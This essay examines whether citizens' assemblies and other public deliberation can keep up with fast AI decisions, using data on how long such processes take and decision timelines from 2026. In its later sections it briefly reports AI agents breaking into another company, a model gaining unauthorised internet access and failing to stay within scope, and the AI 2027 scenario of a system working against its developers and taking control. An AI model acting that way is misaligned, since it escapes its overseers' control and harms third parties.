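# Public deliberation and the speed of AI decisions

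## The objection and its terms

Citizens' assemblies and similar bodies bring together members of the public to study and debate a question, then recommend what a government or company should do. They take months. The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, whose topics included artificial intelligence (AI), gathered about 150 randomly selected people for three sessions over three months before it gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. AI companies can act within a day. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised outside evaluators employee-like access to his company's systems. Landemore and Tang (2026), who advocate citizens' assemblies, note in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*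 that Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, made the same promise within hours.

Many people conclude from contrasts like this that public deliberation cannot guide the most consequential choices about AI. The contrast is loose, however, because people sometimes decide quickly when they don't have to. Nothing obliged Altman to answer the same day.

### Terms

Public deliberation is a process in which members of the public learn about a question, exchange reasons and reach considered judgments. A poll or a vote alone does not qualify. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll which found that 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data center construction. The poll measured current opinion, and respondents did not have to hear the case for the other side or work out what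 would have to happen before a pause could end.

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually about 100, who meet over many days and make recommendations. Organisers choose the members by lottery, a method called sortition, so that the group mirrors the population. A group formed this way is a "mini-public", a term that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* traces through recent research on AI and democracy. A citizens' jury or panel is smaller and shorter, typically about 35 people who meet for about four days. Organisers use these names loosely. The European body of 150 is a "panel", while Snohomish County in the US state of Washington held a "civic assembly" of 40 residents on how the county government should use AI. The residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the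 Age of AI* puts their work at more than 1,000 hours in total, an average of more than 25 hours each.

A consultation is a call by a public body or company for comments from anyone who wishes to respond, without random selection. It can be very fast. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore points to a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its model Claude, across 159 countries, in a single week. This was close to a very large consultation, but the users spoke to the interviewer and not to one another.

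"Short timelines" is the view that AI able to do most intellectual work, including AI research, will probably arrive within a few years. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, an essay that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It tells the story of a race to superintelligence month by month until late 2027. "Crunch time" is the possibly brief period when AI does much of AI research but is not yet beyond human control, and consequential choices come close together. The two ideas are separable, since someone who expects such AI only in 2045 may still expect a short crunch time. That person would have two decades to prepare for it.

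A decision window is the time from when a choice becomes necessary until it is made or can no longer be changed. Sometimes only the decision closes the window, and the people in charge can extend it by waiting. In other cases events close it, as when a company's model leaks and nobody can call back the copies.

### The argument

In these terms the objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Legitimate public deliberation takes months.
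2. The decisive choices about advanced AI will fall in decision windows of weeks or less.
3. Deliberation that ends after the window has closed cannot shape the choice.

Therefore, public deliberation cannot guide the decisive choices about advanced AI.

The conclusion follows only if deliberation begins when the choice arises, an assumption that proponents of the argument seldom state. A three-month process comes too late for a two-week window only if it starts when the window opens or shortly before. The assumption fits much current practice. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes the weakest form of public involvement as one that an authority starts ad hoc, at a time and on a question of its choosing, and places the best-known exercises by AI companies in that category.

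A little notation makes the gap exact. Let D be the length of the deliberation, W the length of the decision window, and L the lead, meaning how long before the window opens the deliberation begins. The result arrives in time if

D ≤ W + L.

The unstated assumption is that L is zero. If D is thirteen weeks and W is two, the result then arrives eleven weeks late. If the decision can still be revised for a period R after it is made, the condition relaxes to D ≤ W + L + R.

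Every reply to the objection changes one of these quantities. Faster deliberation, whether AI helps people deliberate or AI agents speak for people who are absent, reduces D and so challenges premise 1. Pauses lengthen W and so challenge premise 2. Provisional decisions, which officials or companies make quickly and which expire or must go to review unless a slower process confirms them, weaken premise 3 by creating R. The remaining replies dispute the unstated assumption rather than the three premises. They include standing principles, which are rules or priorities that people settle beforehand by deliberation, and triggers, which are measurable conditions, agreed in advance, that start a stated action. Both depend on a large L.

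The replies can be combined to close the gap. For example, a four-week pause extends a two-week window to six weeks, which is enough time for a process that has been cut to six weeks. But the inequality leaves out a cost of starting early. People who deliberate a year ahead can describe the coming choice only in general terms, so their answer may not fit the choice that arrives.

Premise 2 also depends on which choices count as decisive. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates four tasks: stating values and acceptable risks, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. The post leaves diagnosis to specialists because it requires speed and expert knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. For emergencies, it proposes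 that an assembly set the bounds of permissible action in advance and that officials act within them. Similarly, Ovadya and colleagues' checklist for authorities treats an emergency as a reason to hand over less power to a democratic process. Ordinary time pressure can favour handing over either more or less, because an authority can set up processes that suit the time available. The objection is therefore strongest for incidents and weaker for questions people can see coming, such as how much risk a company may accept before it releases a model.

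Elected legislatures are slow too. According to the summary of his essay in Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Amodei thinks regulation is the most effective way to slow AI down, but wants voluntary coordination in the meantime because laws take time to pass. If windows really are a few weeks long, premise 2 counts against legislatures as well as assemblies.

A related complaint is that democratic processes would hold AI back and weaken democratic countries against their rivals. Ovadya and colleagues answer that such processes can be very slow but need not be, given investment in better ones. That dispute is about whether deliberation would delay AI, whereas the objection here would hold even if everyone welcomed a delay but nobody could bring it about.

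### Who raises it

Supporters of deliberation acknowledge its slowness as plainly as its critics do. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, counts over 1,000 assemblies, juries and related forums worldwide and concedes that they are "resource-intensive, slow, and hard to scale". *Habermolt* (2026), which presents a platform where AI agents deliberate for people, makes the same complaint about cost and slowness. Landemore, Sorota and Tang's *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023) argued for choosing citizens at random to govern AI. In 2026, Landemore still thinks a global citizens' assembly would be right if there were a few years to spare, but she adds that "we may not have that much time" and proposes starting with something faster.

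People who work on digital democracy and people who work on AI safety came to this problem with different concerns. As Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang had introduced online forums on AI called Alignment Assemblies with the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation (TIME, *Audrey Tang*). In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI asked Tang how far a broader public could settle questions of AI policy, and where such methods fail. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* responds directly to the safety literature, offering citizens' assemblies as an answer to an essay series that warns that AI will leave the powerful with no reason to invest in people. Safety strategists stressed how little time there may be. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calls the coming two years possibly the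 most important there will ever be for AI, and Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports a warning by the OpenAI board member Paul Christiano of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. These forecasts are contested, but they explain why the two groups now argue about the same weeks and months.

### Why deliberate at all

If deliberation is slow, companies and governments could do without it. Democratic theory offers three main reasons not to: legitimacy, better judgment and a check on concentrated power.

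The case for legitimacy starts from disagreement about values, which expertise cannot remove. Austin quotes Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. Reasonable people may accept or refuse that trade, and Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make it for them. In *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth (2025) describes how her organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, gathered views in 70 countries on relationships between humans and AI, and found religious people far more opposed than others. A single rule from one company would override somebody's considered view, and people are more likely to accept a rule if they had a fair part in making it.

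Public deliberation could improve judgment because people far from the centre know things that the centre does not. Siddarth describes how language models offer an easy way round India's restrictions on ultrasound, which exist because of sex-selective abortion, and says that developers who test their models in a small part of the world miss hundreds of such problems. There is also some support from one experiment. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up principles with about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and trained a model on them, and Landemore reports that it was less biased than the standard model in some areas. However, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the benefit of diverse minds shrinks as problems grow in scope and complexity, and AI policy is a large and complex problem.

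Siddarth thinks the check on power may matter most. Concentrated power is efficient and allows quick decisions, and people often notice that it needed a constraint only after it has been used in a way they did not want, so the constraint has to exist beforehand. She also warns that asking people for their views does not constrain power, because the people who answer usually have no leverage over those who asked.

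### Three tests

A reply that saves time but loses these goods merely replaces deliberation with something faster. Three questions therefore apply to each reply.

Public deliberation is in time only if it produces a result before the decision is made, or while the decision can still be revised, and the result is specific enough to use. For example, a statement that AI should be safe is too general to settle any decision, even if it is available early.

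Deliberation requires participants to learn, exchange reasons and have a real chance of changing their minds, and the group should resemble the public. Legitimacy and better judgment both depend on these conditions. In an address summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz criticises the exercises run by AI companies because some were digital only, drew on narrow samples or screened out people who knew nothing about AI. Anthis and colleagues point out that existing AI tools for deliberation still need a human to supply each contribution when it is needed. Their own AI agents remove that need, so the person an agent represents may not have deliberated.

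A public process checks power only if it binds the decision-maker to some degree. Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for this. At level 0 the authority decides alone, and at level 1 the public process only informs its decision. At level 2 the process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. Level 3 removes the veto. At level 4 the authority commits in advance to a binding process that starts automatically when a given condition is met, and at level 5 democratic bodies also control when and how such processes run. Anthropic's exercise with 1,000 Americans arguably reached level 1, as did the Community Forums on AI held by Meta, the owner of Facebook. The European panel is also at level 1, since the Commission has said only that the recommendations will inform its work.

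Ovadya and colleagues caution that moving up the levels of this scale can tie an authority to a bad decision if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. A hurried process may do more harm if it is binding than if it is advisory, so a reply that is faster because the deliberation was less careful has a weaker claim to bind anyone.

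## Why deliberation takes months

The members of a citizens' jury usually spend about four days together, but the process takes months. Before the first meeting, organisers have to decide on a question, find the members and prepare the evidence. The meetings are often weeks apart, and after the last one officials have to answer the recommendations. The objection's first premise, that legitimate public deliberation takes months, is therefore about the whole process, and some parts of it are easier to shorten than others.

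### The phases

DemocracyNext's *Citizens' Jury Timeline and tasks* is a month-by-month template for a small jury that meets for only four or five days. The schedule begins with choosing a question in May 2023, and the authority's written response comes in January or February 2024.

Organisers spend the early weeks on the mandate and the question. In May the commissioning authority, usually a public body, picks a problem and turns it into a question that citizens can answer. By the end of June it has also invited tenders, appointed an outside operator to run the jury, and set up groups to manage the project, oversee it and select the evidence. The operator comes from outside so that the authority cannot steer the result. According to DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, organisers generally need at least two months to secure a clear commitment from the authority and design the process.

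A narrow question can save time later. newDemocracy Foundation and UN Democracy Fund's *Enabling National Initiatives to Take Democracy Beyond Elections* (2018), a handbook for governments, gives the example of a time-limited project on a gender equality bill. Citizens did not have to discuss whether the bill should exist, because the government had already decided to write it. The government asked them only which quotas would be fair and how best to implement them.

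Recruitment by lot usually has two stages. Organisers first invite a large random sample, often 10,000 to 30,000 people. They then hold a second lottery among those who volunteer to select a group that matches the population by age, gender, location and some measure of income or education. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who analysed deliberative processes for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that two-stage selection took three to eight weeks.

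Preparing the evidence often takes longer. A group of academics, other experts and interested parties with differing views chooses the speakers and puts together an information kit, which DemocracyNext suggests should be 50 to 200 pages long. Balance matters because people who think the material is slanted will not trust the recommendations. Among the 98 cases for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data, 48% needed at least 12 weeks to prepare materials and agendas before the first meeting, and 98% needed at least five weeks. Recruitment is additional work, but organisers can do it at the same time.

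At the meetings, members hear experts and question them, and in about a third of the OECD's cases they could also ask for further information or invite speakers of their own. They weigh the options in small groups, usually with trained facilitators, and draft recommendations. Members normally vote on the final set, and a minority report may record the views that lost. Groups often run out of time at this point, so the newDemocracy Foundation and UN Democracy Fund advise members to agree on basic recommendations before the end of the second-last session, while there is still a chance to add another session. In DemocracyNext's template, the meetings take four or five days in October and November.

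In December the authority receives the recommendations in person and gives an initial response, and the written response follows one or two months later. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* adds a progress report three months after the assembly and further reports every six months. In an urgent case the response need not add much time, since the authority could respond by making the decision. But the authority needs some time to consider the recommendations, or the process has no influence. In the 55 OECD cases with data on the outcome, authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of cases and none in 11%. These figures may overstate how often authorities act on recommendations, because an authority that ignored them has less reason to keep a record of it.

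DemocracyNext's jury takes about five months before anyone meets, up to two months for the meetings, and two or three more for the response. The newDemocracy Foundation and UN Democracy Fund give a shorter typical length of around six months for the whole process.

### Meeting time and waiting time

The OECD made the largest comparison of these processes, collecting 289 cases from around the world in 2020. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* sorts them into 12 models and calculates averages for each. Six of the rows matter most here.

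| Model | People per panel | Meeting days | Weeks from first to last meeting | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 | 6 |
| Citizens' jury or panel, meetings spread out | 35 | 4.1 | 7 | 90 |
| Citizens' jury or panel, consecutive days | 30 | 3.4 | 0 | 23 |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 | 19 |
| Citizens' Initiative Review | 22 | 4.4 | 0 | 8 |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | 0 | 14 |

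A zero means the members met on consecutive days. The spans run from the first meeting to the last, so they leave out the preparation and the official response.

The 47-week figure for citizens' assemblies is a poor general rule because it rests on six cases, and governments mostly gave those assemblies constitutional or electoral questions that had divided their countries for years. The Irish assembly of 2016–2018 dealt with five subjects, including abortion, climate change and the ageing population. The OECD also moved five processes whose organisers had called them citizens' assemblies into the jury category because they were shorter and simpler. Many processes now called citizens' assemblies are closer to those in the seven-week row.

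In both models with long spans, most of the period falls between meetings. An assembly meets on roughly one day in 17, and a jury with spread-out meetings on one day in 12. During the gaps, organisers can find more experts and prepare answers when members ask about something the original material did not cover. Members can read and reflect, and perhaps find that an argument they first accepted no longer convinces them. Assemblies also take in evidence from the wider public through hearings and written submissions. Most members have jobs or families, so it is easier for them to give up several weekends than three weeks in a row.

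Practitioners disagree about how necessary the gaps between meetings are. *How do I setup a citizens' assembly?*, a guide from Involve, a British organisation that runs assemblies, lists this time for reflection as essential. Organisers in Canada and Australia spread their juries over several weekends because they regard this as crucial to learning. However, Ned Crosby, the American political scientist who developed the citizens' jury in 1971, designed it to run for three to six consecutive days.

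The Citizens' Initiative Review, which Crosby helped develop in the US state of Oregon, is also quick. About 22 randomly chosen residents study a proposal that is going to a public vote. They hear directly from the campaigns and independent experts rather than receiving briefing papers in advance, because any document the organisers wrote could provoke political complaints. After about four days, they publish a statement of the key facts and the strongest arguments on each side, which the state sends to every voter. The review can be this quick partly because other people have already written the proposal and set the date of the vote.

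Preparation is harder to remove than waiting. If an authority has already agreed to hold a jury and has an operator ready, the jury could report about six weeks after the order to begin, with five weeks of preparation, recruitment during the same weeks, and meetings on consecutive days. With 12 weeks of preparation and meetings spread over seven weeks, it would take 19 weeks. D in the inequality is then six weeks at the fast end, so a jury that has to report within a two-week decision window must start at least four weeks before the window opens. The six-week figure is optimistic, since five weeks of preparation was close to the minimum in the OECD's data, which covered all types of process. Still, existing methods can produce a result in well under three months if the authority has done the political groundwork.

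### What the extra days buy

The models also differ in what they produce. Česnulaitytė distinguishes detailed recommendations, which take citizens four days or more on average, from considered opinion, which takes less time. A deliberative poll produces considered opinion. Participants answer the same survey before and after hearing from experts and discussing the subject in small groups, and the result shows how their opinions changed. They have little room to propose options the organisers did not think of.

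A few days of deliberation is enough for some decisions. In 2017 the South Korean government convened 471 citizens for three days to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They favoured resuming construction, and the government did so. The choice was consequential but simple to state, and the participants did not have to write an energy policy.

A consensus conference takes about four days and gives a small group more freedom. The Danish Board of Technology developed the format in 1987 to assess new technologies. The citizens spend a preparatory weekend choosing questions for a panel of scientists and policymakers. At the conference, they question the panel and write recommendations they can all accept. In a 1999 conference on gene technology in food, 14 citizens recommended a new office to ensure the labelling of genetically modified products and a licence fee for the companies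 that sell them. These recommendations are more specific than a survey result, but 14 people can represent only a small part of a country's range of views.

The people who write guidance on public deliberation are uneasy about using short formats for urgent decisions. In their handbook, the newDemocracy Foundation and UN Democracy Fund accept short formats when a decision must come quickly and most people agree that there are few possible answers, because "some deliberation is better than none". They also warn that cutting the time leads to rushed decisions and damages trust. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, an American research organisation, which rules out public deliberation when an issue requires an immediate response. The checklist also rules out questions that need only a yes or no, which would have excluded the South Korean government's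 public deliberation on the reactors.

Česnulaitytė thinks longer processes are likely to produce more detailed and considered recommendations, because members have more time to learn and talk. This is plausible, but the OECD comparison did not test it. The table records how long each process lasted and what sort of output it produced, but not how good the output was. Comparing long and short processes would also be misleading, because authorities give the hardest questions to the longest ones. A fair test would give the same question to similar groups for different lengths of time.

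The evaluations of the cases in the OECD's collection provide little evidence on the value of extra time. In 67% of cases, organisers evaluated the process by surveying participants anonymously. Academics analysed 17%, and independent evaluators examined only 7%. Participants can report that they felt rushed, but they cannot easily tell whether another two days would have changed their conclusions.

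In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed the members of an Australian citizens' jury and found that their attitudes shifted more in the information phase than in the formal discussion that came after. If this is typical, organisers who need to save time should shorten the discussion rather than the information phase. But the study covered one small jury, and a change of view is not necessarily an improvement. The finding also does not imply that people could read the evidence at home instead, since jurors in an information phase also question witnesses and hear one another's questions.

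Without better evidence, practitioners rely on rules of thumb. DemocracyNext recommends at least four full days, or about 40 hours. Involve sets a minimum of 30 hours over four days and considers 45 hours desirable, and the newDemocracy Foundation and UN Democracy Fund start from 40 hours. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people contributed to several of these standards. Claudia Chwalisz, for example, led the OECD's work on the subject, founded DemocracyNext, and is credited as a contributor in the handbook. Four days seems a sensible minimum for recommendations on a complicated subject, but nobody has shown that three days would be too few.

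Another argument for taking time concerns the participants more than the decision. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that people who deliberate practise skills that democracy needs, such as listening, examining their own beliefs and tolerating conflict, and that shortcuts could weaken those skills. They also hypothesise that decisions are more trustworthy when the process exercises those skills. Even if they are right, this is a stronger argument against shortening every process than against shortening one that faces a real deadline.

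### Two European timetables

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience took six months from the start of recruitment to its final recommendations, according to *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026), an article by the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie. Recruiters went door to door in 150 randomly selected places across the European Union from 22 May to 7 June 2026. The panel first met on 18 September, almost 15 weeks after the recruiters had finished. It held one weekend session in Brussels, one online in October and a last one in Brussels from 20 to 22 November, when its members completed their recommendations.

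The process therefore took six months from the first doorstep visit to the final text, not counting the European Commission's planning. Members met on nine days at most, spread across just over nine weeks. Some of the work was unavoidably slow. Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*, the organiser's account, mentions interpretation in 24 languages so that everyone could speak their own. The subject was also very broad, and members used the first session to decide which problems to concentrate on. They chose four, one of which combined media literacy, AI and digital sovereignty.

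But the Commission had no urgent reason to finish sooner, because the recommendations were only advisory and no particular decision depended on the date. An earlier panel on emergency preparedness also brought together 150 people and lasted almost three months, according to the European Commission's *Commission receives 20 citizens' recommendations to strengthen emergency preparedness in the EU* (2026). Three months seems to be the Commission's standard length for a panel, so it is little evidence of how quickly 150 Europeans could reach a considered view if they had to.

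Consultation can be just as slow when it has to produce a detailed text. On 30 July 2024 the European Commission invited participants to help draw up a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks. The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission held the opening meeting on 30 September with nearly 1,000 participants, many from professional organisations, and planned to have the code ready by May 2025.

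Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists the later steps. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, and the final version came out on 10 July. Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission* reports that this was more than two months after the original deadline.

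The code took 49 weeks from the invitation to the final text, even though the process involved no lottery and no ordinary citizens who had to learn about AI from the beginning. Thirteen independent experts drafted it and, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), drew on contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others.

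The dates also show that collecting comments took up little of the final stage. Participants had 19 days to respond to the third draft, and the final version came more than 14 weeks after the comment period ended. Even a tool that gathered every comment instantly would have saved less than three weeks. The timetable does not show how much of the remaining time the drafters spent on revision and how much on negotiation or official approval.

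## How quickly decisive AI choices are made

If the groundwork is already done, a citizens' jury could report about six weeks after being told to begin. People may think this is too slow for different reasons. They may believe that powerful AI will arrive within a year or two, that events will move very quickly once it does, or that someone must make a particular decision within days. Any one of these could be true without the others.

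### Three durations

Let T be the time left before crunch time begins, C the length of crunch time, and W the decision window for a single choice, as before. Suppose a window opens s weeks into crunch time, where s lies between zero and C. A process that starts today then has a lead of L = T + s, and its result arrives in time if

D ≤ W + T + s.

For example, suppose crunch time is a year away and a two-week window opens ten weeks into it. A process that starts today has 64 weeks before the window closes, which is enough for a citizens' jury and perhaps for a full assembly. If crunch time has already begun and the same two-week window opens in ten weeks, the process has only 12 weeks, which is enough for the fastest jury but not for one that takes 19 weeks.

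A short window rules out deliberation only if nobody could have started it earlier, either because T is short or because nobody saw the question coming. A long T does not lengthen any window, so a company may still have to respond to a security breach within hours even if crunch time is decades away. When C is short, many windows open close together, and the same officials, experts and citizens cannot attend to all of them.

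### The length of crunch time

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, described "crunch time" in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In her account, the warning sign is that AI has automated all or nearly all research at the leading AI company. Progress that would otherwise have taken 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. AI systems might not be very dangerous at the start of this period, but they could quickly become so.

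Cotra wants society to spend the period using AI systems less for research on improving AI and more for protection, such as aligning the next models, repairing software before attackers exploit it and defending against new diseases. The leading company would have little reason to do this alone, because a rival could catch up. But if everyone could see that superintelligence was six, 12 or 18 months away, companies and governments might coordinate.

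Her plan works only if people can see crunch time approaching and it lasts at least six months or a year even without a drastic slowdown. She says the plan would fail if AI went from general competence to superintelligence in days or weeks, and that people probably would not notice before it was too late.

Public deliberation also depends on how long crunch time lasts and whether people know it has begun. Six months is enough for a citizens' jury, or several fast ones, but not for an Irish-style citizens' assembly. If crunch time lasts only weeks, citizens can contribute only what they have settled beforehand. Cotra thinks news that it has begun might well leak from a company, but she doubts that rumours at San Francisco parties would move governments the way clear, official information would. If a company kept quiet for the first three months of a six-month crunch time, the public would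 have 13 weeks left.

She also worries about the order in which AI acquires its abilities. AI companies can train models on coding because they can quickly check whether the code runs. They have no such check for policy design, negotiation or moral philosophy, so AI may be much weaker at these. Crunch time could then be well under way before AI can do much to help people reach a considered agreement.

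Crunch time had not begun by mid-2026 under Cotra's standard of nearly full automation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's agents became more successful at several kinds of task between January and July, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Crunch time was closer by November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement on the company's own scale.

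Companies have some control over C. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this wait absurdly short. If six more generations of models would lead to the dangerous level, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add 12 weeks at most. Amodei proposes a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months on the same assumption.

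### Why decisions may not keep pace

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that faster technological progress leaves people with less time to decide, because human thought and institutional schedules will not speed up with the technology. This is not obvious, since AI could speed up decisions too.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, concludes that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. The paper estimates that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year. This growth hardly affects total research while AI contributes little.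 But once AI does as much research as humans do, the total would grow about 13-fold in the next year, from two units (one human and one AI) to roughly 26.

This depends on current trends continuing until AI matches human researchers. Even then, more research effort may not produce proportionally more progress, and the two authors expect smaller gains in fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

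If every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. But people cannot learn or talk ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have rigid schedules. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Dropping the rule would have saved time but given the public less warning.

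Their best-known illustration is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At ten times the speed, the 13-day crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. The Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

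The example is good evidence that even experienced leaders make worse decisions in hours than in days. It is weaker evidence about the public, since 13 days was already too short for a citizens' jury. Deciding faster would have taken away the leaders' time to deliberate with one another.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to later AI systems. A superintelligent AI that reliably did what people wanted could solve some of them and give valuable advice on others. But people cannot defer a problem that arrives before such an AI exists, or one that they can solve only early on. One example of the second kind is agreeing to share power, perhaps because people are more willing to do so while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Early precedents and long time lags are further reasons to act before superintelligence arrives.

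Their other example of work that cannot wait is reforming slow-moving institutions. Bodies for public deliberation seem to be among them. A government that waits for AI to design a better citizens' assembly may get the design in an afternoon, but it would still have to win political support, pass any necessary law and persuade people to trust the result.

### Decisions made in 2026

Forecasts of crunch time are speculative, but announcements by AI companies give dates for several consequential decisions in 2026. The first two rows of the table cover the time before OpenAI reached a conclusion or released a model. The other rows show how long a company held something back, which may be much longer than its executives took to decide on the delay.

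| Decision | Dates in 2026 | Length | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judges whether Astra might have critical cyber capability | Early August | A few days | OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day |
| OpenAI prepares and releases Astra | 7 August to 3 September | 27 days | OpenAI confirmed the capability level two days before release |
| OpenAI pauses some training after the July breach | Before 18 August | Two weeks | OpenAI announced the pause after it had ended |
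| OpenAI pauses training again | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra and releases GPT-6.2 Astra | 28 September to 17 November | 50 days | OpenAI said in September why it was holding back the model |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | November to January 2027 | At least six weeks | Anthropic told investors in October and published an essay on 30 November |

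The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's next leading model. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the previous night, after tests over the preceding few days, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

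On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, described the safeguards as good enough for release, and said the model would be available "soon". The release began two days later. The company had promised more details at launch, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long report on the model's tests and safeguards, is dated 3 September. The public therefore had 27 days' notice of a possible problem and two days' notice of the confirmed level, but could not read the full report before the day of release. A six-week jury that began on 7 August would have reported on 18 September, 15 days after the release began.

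In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which led to OpenAI's first pause. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. The public learned about the pause on 18 August from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and product work continued.

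In September a research model gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even a public body ready to meet at once could not have advised on the restart unless OpenAI had privately told it the date.

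OpenAI's shortest deadline for a response is 30 minutes. If its monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within that time that the alert is a false alarm. No public process could help with such an alert. But citizens could discuss the rule itself, because the company chose it in advance and stopping when staff are unsure involves a judgment about acceptable risk.

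Some decisions later in the year took longer. In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its replacement came out 50 days later. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Both periods are long enough for a six-week jury if organisers could start at once.

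The dates come from the companies and show when each one acted, not the latest it could have acted. OpenAI could have released Astra in October, so the fact that it took 27 days to decide does not prove that it had to decide within that time.

### A forecast decision and the time left

The scenario *AI 2027* imagines a much more consequential choice than any of these. In October 2027, a leaked memo reveals that researchers at the leading American company suspect their newest AI system of working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using it or to slow down and fall back on safer systems. The evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only a couple of months behind. The story has two endings: in one, the committee keeps using the AI and humanity loses control, and in the other, it slows down and humans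 remain in charge, although very few of them hold the power. The public learns of the danger from the leak and is angry, but has no part in the decision.

The scenario's committee and deadline are fictional, so they are not evidence that such a window will be short. But some of its features already exist. In 2026 small groups inside companies decided whether to continue training after their own systems had misbehaved, while competitors were close behind. If the forecast is right, who sits on the committee matters more than any consultation after the leak, and people could choose its members long before the memo exists.

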